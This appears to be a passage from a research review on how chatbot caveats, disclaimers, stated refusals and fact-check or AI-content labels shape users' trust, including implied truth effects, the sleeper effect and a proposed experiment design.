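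People checked answers more often, relative to accepting them, when the answer contained a caveat. The ratios below compare answers with and without each feature, after adjustment for factors such as topic, length and model. A ratio of 1.47 means that checking, relative to accepting, was 1.47 times as common when the feature was present.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
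| Uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Suppose that of every 100 users who get an answer without a disclaimer, 70 accept it, 12 check it and 18 challenge it. Based on the ratios for disclaimers, about 59 would accept an answer with a disclaimer.

This suggests that some people notice disclaimers in everyday use, but it is weak evidence that disclaimers cause doubt. Chatbots may add them to answers about difficult or risky subjects, which users would question anyway. Someone who challenges a refusal may only be annoyed that the chatbot won't help. The conversations also don't record what users looked up elsewhere or what they decided. And a user who asks "Are you sure?" is still relying on the chatbot that may have made the mistake.

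### Finding the mistake

Links let people check a chatbot's claims against other sources. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The records may not include every link that users saw.

The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much links can help. The AI answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with or without a short explanation, and with or without three links, most of which led to accurate and relevant pages.

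| Answers people agreed with | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

An answer with no links or explanation won more agreement when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding links raised agreement by about 6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 10 points when the AI was wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement in both cases. Longer explanations similarly raised people's confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

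Most people who opened a link when the AI was wrong still didn't answer correctly. When the AI gave a wrong answer with links, participants clicked on at least one about a quarter of the time. Of those who clicked, 37.0% gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. Since participants chose whether to click, some of that difference may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

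People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In one contradictory explanation, the AI agreed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. That would give the reader a specific problem to look at.

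Web searches were less useful in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate. This may be largely because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict. For the mirror question, several sites wrongly give the answer as elephants instead of dolphins. People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, but they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of person who consults several AI tools, rather than to their use of the tools.

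Participants who reported greater familiarity with chatbots and related terms were no more likely to check, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing more about AI seemed to help them judge what they found.

### Acting on doubt

People may doubt an answer and still use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 77 people who answered quiz questions, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. One of the habits that distinguished people who relied on the chatbot too much was accepting false information despite some hesitation, so a disclaimer that only made them hesitate would not have helped them.

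The chatbot's manner may also affect this last step. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which praised their questions and added emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used the neutral version, although they were about as likely to check. The evidence is modest (p = 0.03), and warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

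When doubt does change decisions, it can make them worse. In the same experiment, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both wrong and right, and were slightly less accurate overall. However, they rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided the chatbot was wrong.

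## What happens to answers that carry no caveat

Most of the experiments described so far measured how a caveat affects people's trust in the answer it accompanies. But putting caveats on some of a chatbot's answers might also make people trust the answers without one more. A study of only the answers with caveats would miss this effect, even if it were the main drawback of caveats.

### What a missing caveat should mean to a reader

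In the earlier example, a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and adds "I may be wrong" to 20% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Half of the answers with the caveat are right. Of the 68 answers without it, 64 are right, or about 94%.

A reader who knows how this chatbot uses its caveats should therefore trust the answers without one more than the chatbot's overall record would justify. The two adjustments have to balance, because together they make up that record:

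32% × 50% + 68% × 94% = 80%

If the reader already knows the overall figure, caveats can't consistently lower their confidence in some answers without raising it in others.

If the chatbot rarely adds the caveat, an answer without it is only slightly more likely to be right than the average answer. For example, if the chatbot added the caveat to 1% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones, an answer without it would have an 80.5% chance of being right, compared with 80% for all answers.

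Readers go wrong when they draw this inference from caveats that are unrelated to accuracy. Suppose the chatbot adds its caveat to 32 of 100 answers at random, but the reader thinks it mostly marks mistakes, as in the first example. The reader expects about 4 of the 68 answers without a caveat to be wrong, but about 14 are. The reader also expects only 16 of the other 32 to be right, when about 26 are.

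### Fact-check labels on some false headlines

When some items carry warnings, people believe the unlabelled ones more, which is called the implied truth effect. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, trace it to the ambiguity of a missing label. If fact-checkers label only the headlines they find to be false, an unlabelled headline may have passed a check or never been checked.

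They set this out in a model of a reader who follows Bayes' rule. The reader starts with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to check it, and how likely they are to make a mistake. Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are true, and fact-checkers check half of the true ones and half of the false ones without making mistakes. They label 25 headlines as false, which leaves 50 true and 25 false ones without a label. A headline without a label now has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%. If they check only one headline in ten, the chance rises to just 53%.

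In this model, the implied truth effect disappears if the fact-checkers also label the true headlines they have checked. That leaves 25 true and 25 false headlines without a label, so an unlabeled headline again has a 50% chance of being true.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the model in two experiments. In the first, in 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. Some participants saw the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", similar to one Facebook was using, on half of the false headlines. A control group saw no notices.

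On a scale from 0 to 100, the control group rated the accuracy of false headlines at 22.0 on average. In the other group, false headlines averaged 18.7 with the notice and 22.9 without it. True headlines averaged 54.2 in that group and 53.0 in the control group. Overall, the notices lowered ratings of the headlines that had them by 3.2 points and raised ratings of the others by 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.8). The rise was small, but about a third as large as the fall. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing notice meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

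The second experiment, in 2019, used a more obvious label and asked people what they would share. The 1,568 participants all used social media and were willing to share political content on it. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, after reading that the fact-checking website Snopes had checked 75% of them. One group saw "FALSE" stamped in red on 12 of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the true headlines. The last two rows of the table combine headlines with and without a stamp.

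| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with stamp | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with stamp | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |
| True, without stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When "FALSE" stamps were the only stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines that the fact-checkers had missed. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect, as the model predicted. It also made people less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines, which the model did not predict. With "FALSE" stamps alone, 38.3% of people thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% with both kinds. This supports the explanation that people draw conclusions from a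 missing label.

Those conclusions were mostly correct. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The stamps lowered the sharing of false headlines overall, but they also led people to put more trust in the four false headlines without a stamp.

That balance could change if fact-checkers missed more. Labels reduce the average appeal of false items only if the share of false items with a label is greater than:

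rise for unlabelled false items / (rise for unlabelled false items + fall for labelled ones)

The break-even share is 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7), or 32%, in the second experiment and 0.9 / (0.9 + 3.3), or 21%, in the first. Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could do more harm than good if fewer than a third of false headlines have one. However, the calculation assumes that the rise stays the same size when labels are rare. In their model, the rise shrinks if people realise that fact-checkers check very few headlines, and neither experiment tested such a case.

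### Labels that have nothing to do with accuracy

People may also treat a missing label as reassurance even when the label is not about truth. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had an AI-generated image and half had a human-made one. Within each half, six claims were true and six false, so knowing an image's origin did not help in judging the claim.

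A control group saw no labels. Another group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. In the last group, a third of the images were labelled incorrectly, with the label either missing from an AI image or added to a human-made one. Both groups with labels read that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated.

The labels made people slightly better at recognising false claims with AI images, which they judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones, although the difference was tiny (d = 0.05) and only just statistically significant.

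The increased belief in false claims with human-made images looks like an implied truth effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the platform to label every false claim. Another explanation they offer is that the labels drew attention to AI images and left people less alert to ordinary photographs with misleading captions. In that case, people would make the same mistake without drawing any conclusion from the missing label.

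Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found no such effect with text. In the first of their two experiments, 1,976 Americans rated 16 headlines, half of them written by ChatGPT. In one condition, only half of the ChatGPT headlines were labeled as AI-generated, which should have made the unlabeled ones seem human-written. The labels did not significantly change ratings of the unlabeled headlines. In another condition, every false headline was labeled as false, and this did not significantly raise belief in the true headlines either.

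These null results are weak evidence against a small effect. AI labels lowered ratings of labelled headlines by only 2.7 percentage points. If the rise for unlabelled headlines were a third as large, as it was in the 2017 experiment, it would be less than one point, which this experiment probably could not have detected. The comparison was also exploratory. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to images and text. Another possible reason is that their participants had read about a labelling system before they started, which may have encouraged them to look for meaning in the absence of a label.

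### When warnings lower belief in everything

A warning can also have the opposite effect on unlabeled items. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) tested general warnings and labels on particular headlines with 2,994 Americans in May 2017. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, participants rated three true and six false political headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Some first read a general warning about misleading articles, with advice on spotting them. Separately, some saw the label "Disputed" or "Rated false" on four of the six false headlines.

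| | False headlines with a label | False headlines without a label | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning alone | n/a | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" labels alone | −0.24 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" labels alone | −0.34 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones, though the difference between the two drops was not significant. Clayton and colleagues compare this with the tainted truth effect in eyewitness research, in which people warned about misinformation overcorrect and reject accurate details. The result resembles the equal discounting that critics of caveats worry about.

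The labels had no detectable effect on belief in unlabelled headlines. But the researchers point out that their estimates of 0.02 and 0.04 are close to the implied truth effect of about 0.03, on the same scale, that Pennycook and Rand reported in an early version of their study. The 95% confidence interval for "Disputed" labels ran from −0.07 to 0.11, so the experiment could not distinguish an effect of that size from none. The two studies therefore don't conflict, and both suggest that if modest labels raise belief in unlabelled headlines, they do so only slightly.

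The two kinds of warning may also interact. Among people who saw "Rated false" labels, the general warning did not lower belief in true headlines. These people may have used the labels to decide which headlines to doubt, and felt safe trusting the rest. But this is one significant interaction among several the researchers tested, and it could be due to chance.

*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) reviews experiments on general warnings and calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment, people who had seen a warning believed false stories as much as people who hadn't.

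### The missing test with AI answers

There appears to be no published experiment designed to test whether caveats on some of a chatbot's answers increase the influence of its other answers. Researchers would need to show one group caveats on some answers and another group none, then compare how much weight the two groups give to the answers that carry no caveat in either group.

Several studies of AI advice lack a comparison needed to tell whether caveats on some answers change how people judge answers without them. Warren and colleagues showed each person a single chatbot answer, so nobody could compare an answer that had a confidence label with one that didn't. In Todkar's survey, no group saw only texts without disclaimers. The disclaimers on other texts could therefore have raised the ratings of those without, and there would be no way to tell from the survey.

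The results of the 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In two groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with an uncertainty statement, and in a third group none did.

| Answers people agreed with | Group with no caveats | Group with impersonal caveats | Group with first-person caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a caveat | 80.9% | 84.7% | 79.5% |

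Compared with the group that saw no caveats, the group that saw impersonal caveats agreed more often with the answers that had no caveat, and the other group agreed less often. With about 100 people per group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The increase in the impersonal-caveat group came from the AI's right answers. Its agreement with wrong answers was 67.2%, compared with 67.0% in the group that saw no caveats. So there is no sign that a missing caveat made people accept more mistakes, but the experiment was too small to rule it out.

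A second clue comes from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which people seemed to follow a simulated AI more readily on items without an accuracy note. This helped them, because the AI was nearly always right on those items. The same behaviour would have harmed them if the notes had been placed at random.

The problem could also arise within a single answer, if software highlights some of the words. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in online texts. One user remarked that people might assume the rest of the text was fine. That would be a mistake, because a passage without fallacies can still be false. The researchers did not test whether people make this assumption.

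### Caveats that depend on topic, user and chatbot

If people read meaning into a missing caveat, current chatbots could often mislead them. Whether a reply about health includes a competence disclaimer depends heavily on the topic, the user and the model, and none of these is a good guide to whether a particular answer is right.

Variation by topic may be the most dangerous of the three. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to most replies about mental health and to almost none about drug interactions. Someone who asked about both might have concluded that its advice on combining drugs was more reliable, although a mistake there can do serious harm.

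Differences between users are harder to notice because most people see only the replies to their own questions. But a nurse who mentions her job at work and not at home might get fewer referrals at work and think those plainer replies are more certain. Someone who switches between chatbots could think the one with fewer disclaimers is more competent, even though the difference reflects how its developer trained it.

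Any such effect should be weak for many current models. If a model adds a disclaimer to one reply in fifty, a reply without one is too ordinary to affect a reader's confidence much. The effect should be stronger when a chatbot adds caveats to many of its replies but not all, since a plain reply then stands out. It could also be weaker for chatbot answers than for headlines, because people who see fact-check labels know that someone has been checking headlines, while chatbot users have no particular reason to think that anyone has checked the answers without a caveat. On the other hand, users may expect a chatbot that sometimes says "I'm not sure" to say so whenever an answer is uncertain.

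If people trust answers without a caveat more because other answers have one, experiments that compare the two within the same group will exaggerate how much the caveat lowers trust. Researchers can avoid this by adding a group that sees no caveats, but only if they report trust in answers with and without a caveat separately.

### Marking every answer or only a few

If a developer puts the same caveat on every answer, nobody can mistake a missing caveat for a sign of approval. But the caveat then can't help people tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. People may also get used to it and stop noticing it, and those who do notice may discount good advice along with bad, as people did with true headlines after a general warning.

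Marking only some answers can help people choose which ones to doubt, provided the caveats appear on the chatbot's actual errors. How much this helps depends on how many errors the caveats miss. In the example at the start, the chatbot marks 16 of its 20 wrong answers, or 80%, which is well above the thresholds of 21% and 32% from the headline experiments. A chatbot that marked only 2 of the 20, or 10%, would fall below both. Because those thresholds come from political headlines, they are only a rough guide to advice, where one missed error about a drug dose could do more harm than many successful warnings prevent.

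The "TRUE" stamps suggest a third option, in which a chatbot marks both doubtful answers and answers that have passed a check, so that an unmarked answer is clearly unchecked. People might like this. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared ways of showing how factual the parts of an AI answer were, and participants preferred the version that colour-coded every phrase. However, the researchers wrote the answers and scores by hand, and this preference doesn't show that people made better decisions with the colours.

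Positive labels also have drawbacks. In the 2019 experiment, people's willingness to share true headlines left without a "TRUE" stamp fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. People could likewise give less weight to correct advice that nobody had time to check. A mark of approval on a wrong answer would probably do more harm than no mark, so it would have to rest on a real check, such as comparing a stated dose with an official drug database.

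*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that European Union rules currently require labels on AI-generated content but not on human-made content, so people have to guess what a missing label means. In a laboratory study with 30 people, the researchers labelled both AI-generated and human-made faces, and they suggest that labelling both could reduce this ambiguity. They write that it is still untested whether a "human-made" label would make people less confident in unlabelled content.

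## Whether a stated refusal works differently from a mild caveat

A chatbot that gives advice after saying "I can't advise on this" contradicts itself, at least if the reader takes the refusal literally, whereas a mild caveat such as "I may be wrong" is consistent with the advice that follows. The reader has to guess what the refusal was for, and how much weight they give the advice probably depends on that guess.

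Duke University School of Medicine describes a real case in which a user asked a chatbot how to perform a medical procedure at home. The chatbot replied that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions. This was a warning rather than a refusal to help, but it conflicts with the instructions much as a refusal would.

Some of these replies are more consistent than they look. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most American states only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a person's own situation, while anyone may give general legal information. The paper quotes a 2023 reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. The chatbot said that it was not a lawyer but could offer some general information. Such a reply contradicts itself only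 if it goes on to apply the law to the person's situation, for example by telling them whether they still have a job. Most readers probably don't know where the law draws this line, so they can't tell whether the reply they got contradicts itself.

### Three ways to read the refusal

A reader may see the refusal as a legal formality and ignore it. This reading has some basis in history. In 1999 a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing documents such as wills, amounted to practising law. According to Escher and colleagues, the Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. That gave software makers a reason to include one whatever the program's quality.

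Another reader may take the refusal as a sign of real risk. Companies presumably don't want their chatbots to refuse without good reason, so when a chatbot says it can't help, the question may involve a subject where mistakes are dangerous. This reader should give the advice less weight than after "I may be wrong", which could apply to any answer.

A refusal followed by an answer can also suggest that the adviser is making an exception. A pharmacist who says "I'm not supposed to tell you this" seems to be doing the customer a favour, which may make the advice sound more candid or important. A reader who sees a chatbot's refusal this way might follow its advice more closely than if it had answered without refusing first.

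If readers interpret a stated refusal differently, an average could hide large effects. Suppose people give a piece of advice a weight of 0.5 when it has no caveat. After a stated refusal, 60% treat the refusal as a formality and stay at 0.5, 20% take it as a sign of risk and drop to 0.3, and 20% see the answer as an exception and rise to 0.7. The average is still 0.5, even though the refusal changed the weight that 40% of people gave the advice.

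*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports interviews in which people interpreted the same disclaimer very differently. A voice assistant had told them that its information was no alternative to a doctor's advice. One person said the company was just covering itself, and another took the disclaimer as a prompt to do more research. A third said it made the assistant seem more professional, because real companies always have a disclaimer. None of the quoted reactions fits the exception reading, but the disclaimer was a mild caveat adapted from a website's legal notice and hardly sounds like a favour.

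Researchers who study refusals usually classify a reply by what the chatbot does, regardless of what it announces. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that models sometimes announce a refusal and then respond anyway, and they classify a reply by whether it delivers what the user asked for. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) counts a disclaimer followed by an answer as an answer, a choice the researchers made after an internal debate. This approach makes sense for testing whether a model gives out harmful material. But it groups replies that state a refusal and then answer with plain answers, so these counts can't show how common such replies are.

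### The nearest experiments on advice

No published experiment seems to have compared the same advice with a stated refusal, with a mild caveat and with neither. The closest study is *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In August 2025, 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, read 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. Seven replies had a disclaimer. Some disclaimers resembled a stated refusal, such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose", while others said only that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion.

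The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7% for replies with a disclaimer, and from 40.9% to about 88% for replies without one. The replies also differed in accuracy, tone and medical problem, and everyone read them in the same order, so this overlap doesn't show that disclaimers had no effect. The 88.7% was for a reply that told someone to ignore their heartburn because heartburn is never dangerous. About three-quarters of participants thought this advice was inaccurate, which would by itself be a reason to want a second opinion. Denecke and Gabarron analysed all the disclaimers together, so their results can't show whether the ones that resembled a refusal worked differently.

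Bickmore and colleagues had 32 people each read four questions about medication aloud to a simulated assistant, which always gave potentially harmful advice. In half the cases, assigned at random, it then added the disclaimer. People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it.

That is a large difference for one sentence, though it comes from a small sample and from what people said they would do. It is also unclear how many people the disclaimer protected, because people chose to follow the harmful advice 54 times out of 128 across all the cases, and the researchers don't report that number separately with and without the disclaimer. Without it, some of those who decided to call a doctor might have looked for more information instead of taking the drug. The assistant never said that it couldn't help, so the result is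 evidence about a mild caveat that hints at a referral.

### How users rate different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues compared five styles of reply, from outright refusal to full compliance. They gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each, along with a motive to imagine. For example, a participant might imagine asking for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book or as someone who wanted to offend people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Participants rated each one on seven-point scales such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

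| Style | What the reply does | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | Worst |
| Refusal with explanation | Declines and says why | Between direct refusal and partial compliance |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers related information | Slightly below refusal with explanation |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without saying that it is declining | Best of the four forms of refusal |
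| Full compliance | Answers the request | Best |

Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness, less than half as much as direct refusal did. None of the five styles declines a request and then fulfils it. Redirection comes closest, but after declining, the reply helps with a different, safer subject, so it does not contradict itself.

People rated partial compliance above redirection, possibly because they dislike hearing a refusal even when some help follows. But the two styles also give different information, so the refusal may not be the reason.

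The experiment measured perception and preference but not reliance, because participants didn't have to decide whether to act on a reply. They also preferred full compliance when playing someone with a harmful motive, so the ratings partly reflect whether they got what they asked for.

Even after accounting for the motive, Zheng and colleagues found that the style of a reply strongly predicted what people thought the chatbot ought to have done. If people take a chatbot's behaviour as a guide to what is proper, a chatbot that refuses and then gives advice anyway may lead them to conclude that the advice was fine to give. That would weaken the refusal, but the study did not test such replies.

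### Refusing one question and answering another

The exception reading depends on the assumption that people give more weight to advice from an adviser who is willing to refuse. Two experiments tested a version of this idea, but in both, the adviser refused some questions and answered others.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans each rate 18 replies to factual questions. The AI refused zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of its remaining answers were right and half were wrong. People rated the answers as no more accurate when the AI sometimes refused than when it never did, so they apparently did not take refusals as a sign that it answered only when it was sure. They were also less satisfied with a refusal than with a wrong answer, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right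 ones.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 participants make eight decisions about personal finance. One group learned that the AI would give a recommendation only when it judged that its input would help, and saw the message "No advice available" for two of the decisions. The other group got advice every time. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received good advice.

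| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two kinds of people responded significantly differently, but the fall among everyone else was not significant by itself. The comparison also has a weakness, because in cases where one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation for a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. People who were confident in their own judgement may have found this irritating and paid less attention to the AI afterwards. The higher figure of 53.3% might therefore be due as much to the absence of unhelpful advice as to any respect for an AI that withholds advice when appropriate.

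These experiments give little support to the idea that people treat an answer after a refusal as an exception, though there may be some support among confident people who were given a flattering explanation for why the AI withheld advice. The experiments can't settle the matter, because an AI that withholds advice on one question and gives it on the next is being selective, not inconsistent like one that refuses a question and then answers it.

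### What disclaimers do in conversation

People also use disclaimers before doing the thing they disclaim. In *Disclaimers* (1975), the sociologists Hewitt and Stokes argued that speakers use them to prevent their next words from making a bad impression. Someone who says "I'm no expert, but" asks listeners not to hold a mistake against them, which Hewitt and Stokes called hedging. Someone who says "I know this is against the rules, but" admits in advance to breaking a rule and asks listeners to let it pass, which they called a "sin licence".

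In Hewitt and Stokes's terms, "I may be wrong" is a hedge, while "I can't give medical advice", followed by medical advice, is closer to a sin licence, because the speaker acknowledges a rule and then breaks it. On their account, a listener who accepts either phrase carries on with the conversation and judges the speaker less harshly. In neither case does the speaker ask the listener to ignore what comes next. People who bring these habits to a chatbot would hear the refusal as a polite preface, which favours the formality reading. But Hewitt and Stokes analysed how people talk to each other and did not measure whether listeners followed advice.

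Denying an unflattering trait can also make people see more of it in the speaker, as El-Alayli, Myers and colleagues (2008) found in *"I Don't Mean to Sound Arrogant, but…"*. This is probably because the disclaimer mentions the trait and listeners then look for it. Similarly, a person who reads "I'm not a doctor" might look harder for signs of medical ignorance, and "I can't give medical advice" might alert them that the towel and the neck exercises are medical advice.

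If a disclaimer makes people look for the fault it mentions, a stated refusal would work more like a warning. But the experiments on this effect measured impressions of a person's character, and someone who finds a speaker arrogant may still believe what they say. A chatbot that gives a disclaimer is also admitting that it lacks a good quality, whereas someone who says "I don't mean to sound arrogant" is denying a bad one. If the chatbot's advice is sensible, a reader looking for signs of ignorance won't find any.

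### Telling people to disregard what they hear

Taken literally, "I can't advise on this" implies that the reader should not treat what follows as advice. Judges make a similar demand when they tell jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. They found that inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored even when the judge had told jurors to ignore it.

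Jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason. If a chatbot gave a reason for refusing, the user would also learn something about the risk. In the same analysis, evidence gained influence when a lawyer objected to it and the judge then allowed it. This somewhat resembles the exception reading, in which advice seems more important because it was given despite an obstacle.

The comparison with jurors told to disregard evidence has limits. A judge may exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as an illegal search, and jurors who believe the evidence may feel that justice requires them to use it. Someone reading health advice has no such motive to defy the caveat. The judge also has authority over the jury and is separate from the source of the evidence, while a chatbot that refuses and then answers undermines its own instruction. Finally, jurors hear the evidence before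 the instruction, whereas a chatbot usually refuses before it answers.

### Caveat first or caveat last

The order could matter most after some time has passed. In a study during the Second World War, a film changed soldiers' opinions more after several weeks than it had after a few days. Psychologists called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. *Sleeper Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, summarises the most popular explanation, which is that the effect happens when a persuasive message comes with a reason to doubt it, such as an unreliable source. This reason, called a discounting cue, makes the message less persuasive at first, but people later forget the cue or stop connecting it with the message.

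Suppose a message alone would shift opinion by 10 points, but a cue reduces the shift by 8, leaving 2. Six weeks later, the message's effect has faded to 5 points and the cue's to 1. The shift is now 4 points, double the initial 2, even though people have forgotten much of the message.

The sleeper effect is hard to produce. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) ran 16 experiments and a replication of earlier work to find out when it appears. They obtained it reliably when people noted the important arguments in the message, received the cue after the message, and then immediately rated the communicator's trustworthiness. Kumkale and Albarracín's (2004) meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, also found a larger delayed increase in persuasion when the cue came after the message. The increase was also larger when both the arguments and the cue had a strong initial effect, and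 when people were able or motivated to think about the message.

A plausible reason for the difference is that people who see the cue first read the message with suspicion. They think of objections as they read, or pay less attention, so they don't fully absorb the arguments. People who see the cue last have already absorbed the arguments, and the cue is a separate fact that is easy to forget.

For chatbots, this suggests that a caveat should have a more lasting effect at the start of a reply than at the end. A person who reads "I'm not a doctor" after a convincing paragraph about neck exercises may doubt the exercises that evening but recommend them to a friend a month later. The order matters less for advice that people act on immediately, such as trying a warm towel.

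The sleeper effect, in which a caveat wears off over time, also requires the caveat to reduce the answer's influence at first. Readers who treat a stated refusal as a formality would follow the advice as much on the first day as a month later, wherever the refusal appeared. Several experiments found that mild caveats had little or no immediate effect, so the sleeper effect may mainly be a concern for stronger ones.

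There is little direct evidence on whether the order of disclaimer and answer matters. Placement made no significant difference to self-reported influence in Todkar's survey. Spearing and colleagues changed the wording of their warnings along with the position, so their study can't separate the two effects.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could test the type and position of the caveat together. Researchers could use the judge-advisor design and randomly assign participants to one of five groups:

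1. advice with no caveat
2. "I may be wrong about this" before the advice
3. "I may be wrong about this" after the advice
4. "I can't advise on this" before the advice
5. "I can't advise on this" after the advice

Each person would answer several questions, half with right advice and half with wrong advice, to test whether a refusal makes people more discerning or just less trusting. Researchers would measure the weight of advice immediately, then again several weeks later by asking for a new estimate without showing the advice. A sixth group would never see any advice, to measure how much estimates drift without it. At the end, participants would say why they thought the chatbot had included the caveat.

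The three readings predict different results:

| Reading of the refusal | Weight of advice at once, compared with no caveat | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | About the same | About the same |
| Sign of real risk | Lower | Still lower if the refusal came first, but closer to the no-caveat group if it came last |
| Exception | Higher | Less certain, since people may forget that there was an exception |

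Such an experiment would need many participants. For a comparison of two equal groups, the approximate number in each is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.15, the smallest effect of interest to Ibrahim and colleagues, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0225, or about 700 people in each group and 3,500 in the five groups with advice. With 100 people per group, as in some of the experiments on caveats, researchers have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.40 or more.

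Testing whether position matters more for a refusal than for a mild caveat would take even more people, because researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a gap of 0.15 between those differences takes about 1,400 people in each of the four groups with a caveat. If 30% of participants drop out before the follow-up, researchers would need to recruit 1,000 people for every 700 they want to measure weeks later. Averaging each person's results over several questions would make the scores less noisy and reduce the number of people needed.

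Choosing the questions is also difficult. Researchers can't ethically leave people with false advice about drug doses for several weeks, and correcting it after the first session would ruin the follow-up. But "I can't advise on this" would sound absurd as a reply to a question about how many beans are in a jar. Questions about typical costs, such as the average fee for drawing up a will, might be a good compromise. A chatbot could plausibly refuse to answer them, and a wrong figure would do little harm to people who weren't about to pay for a will.
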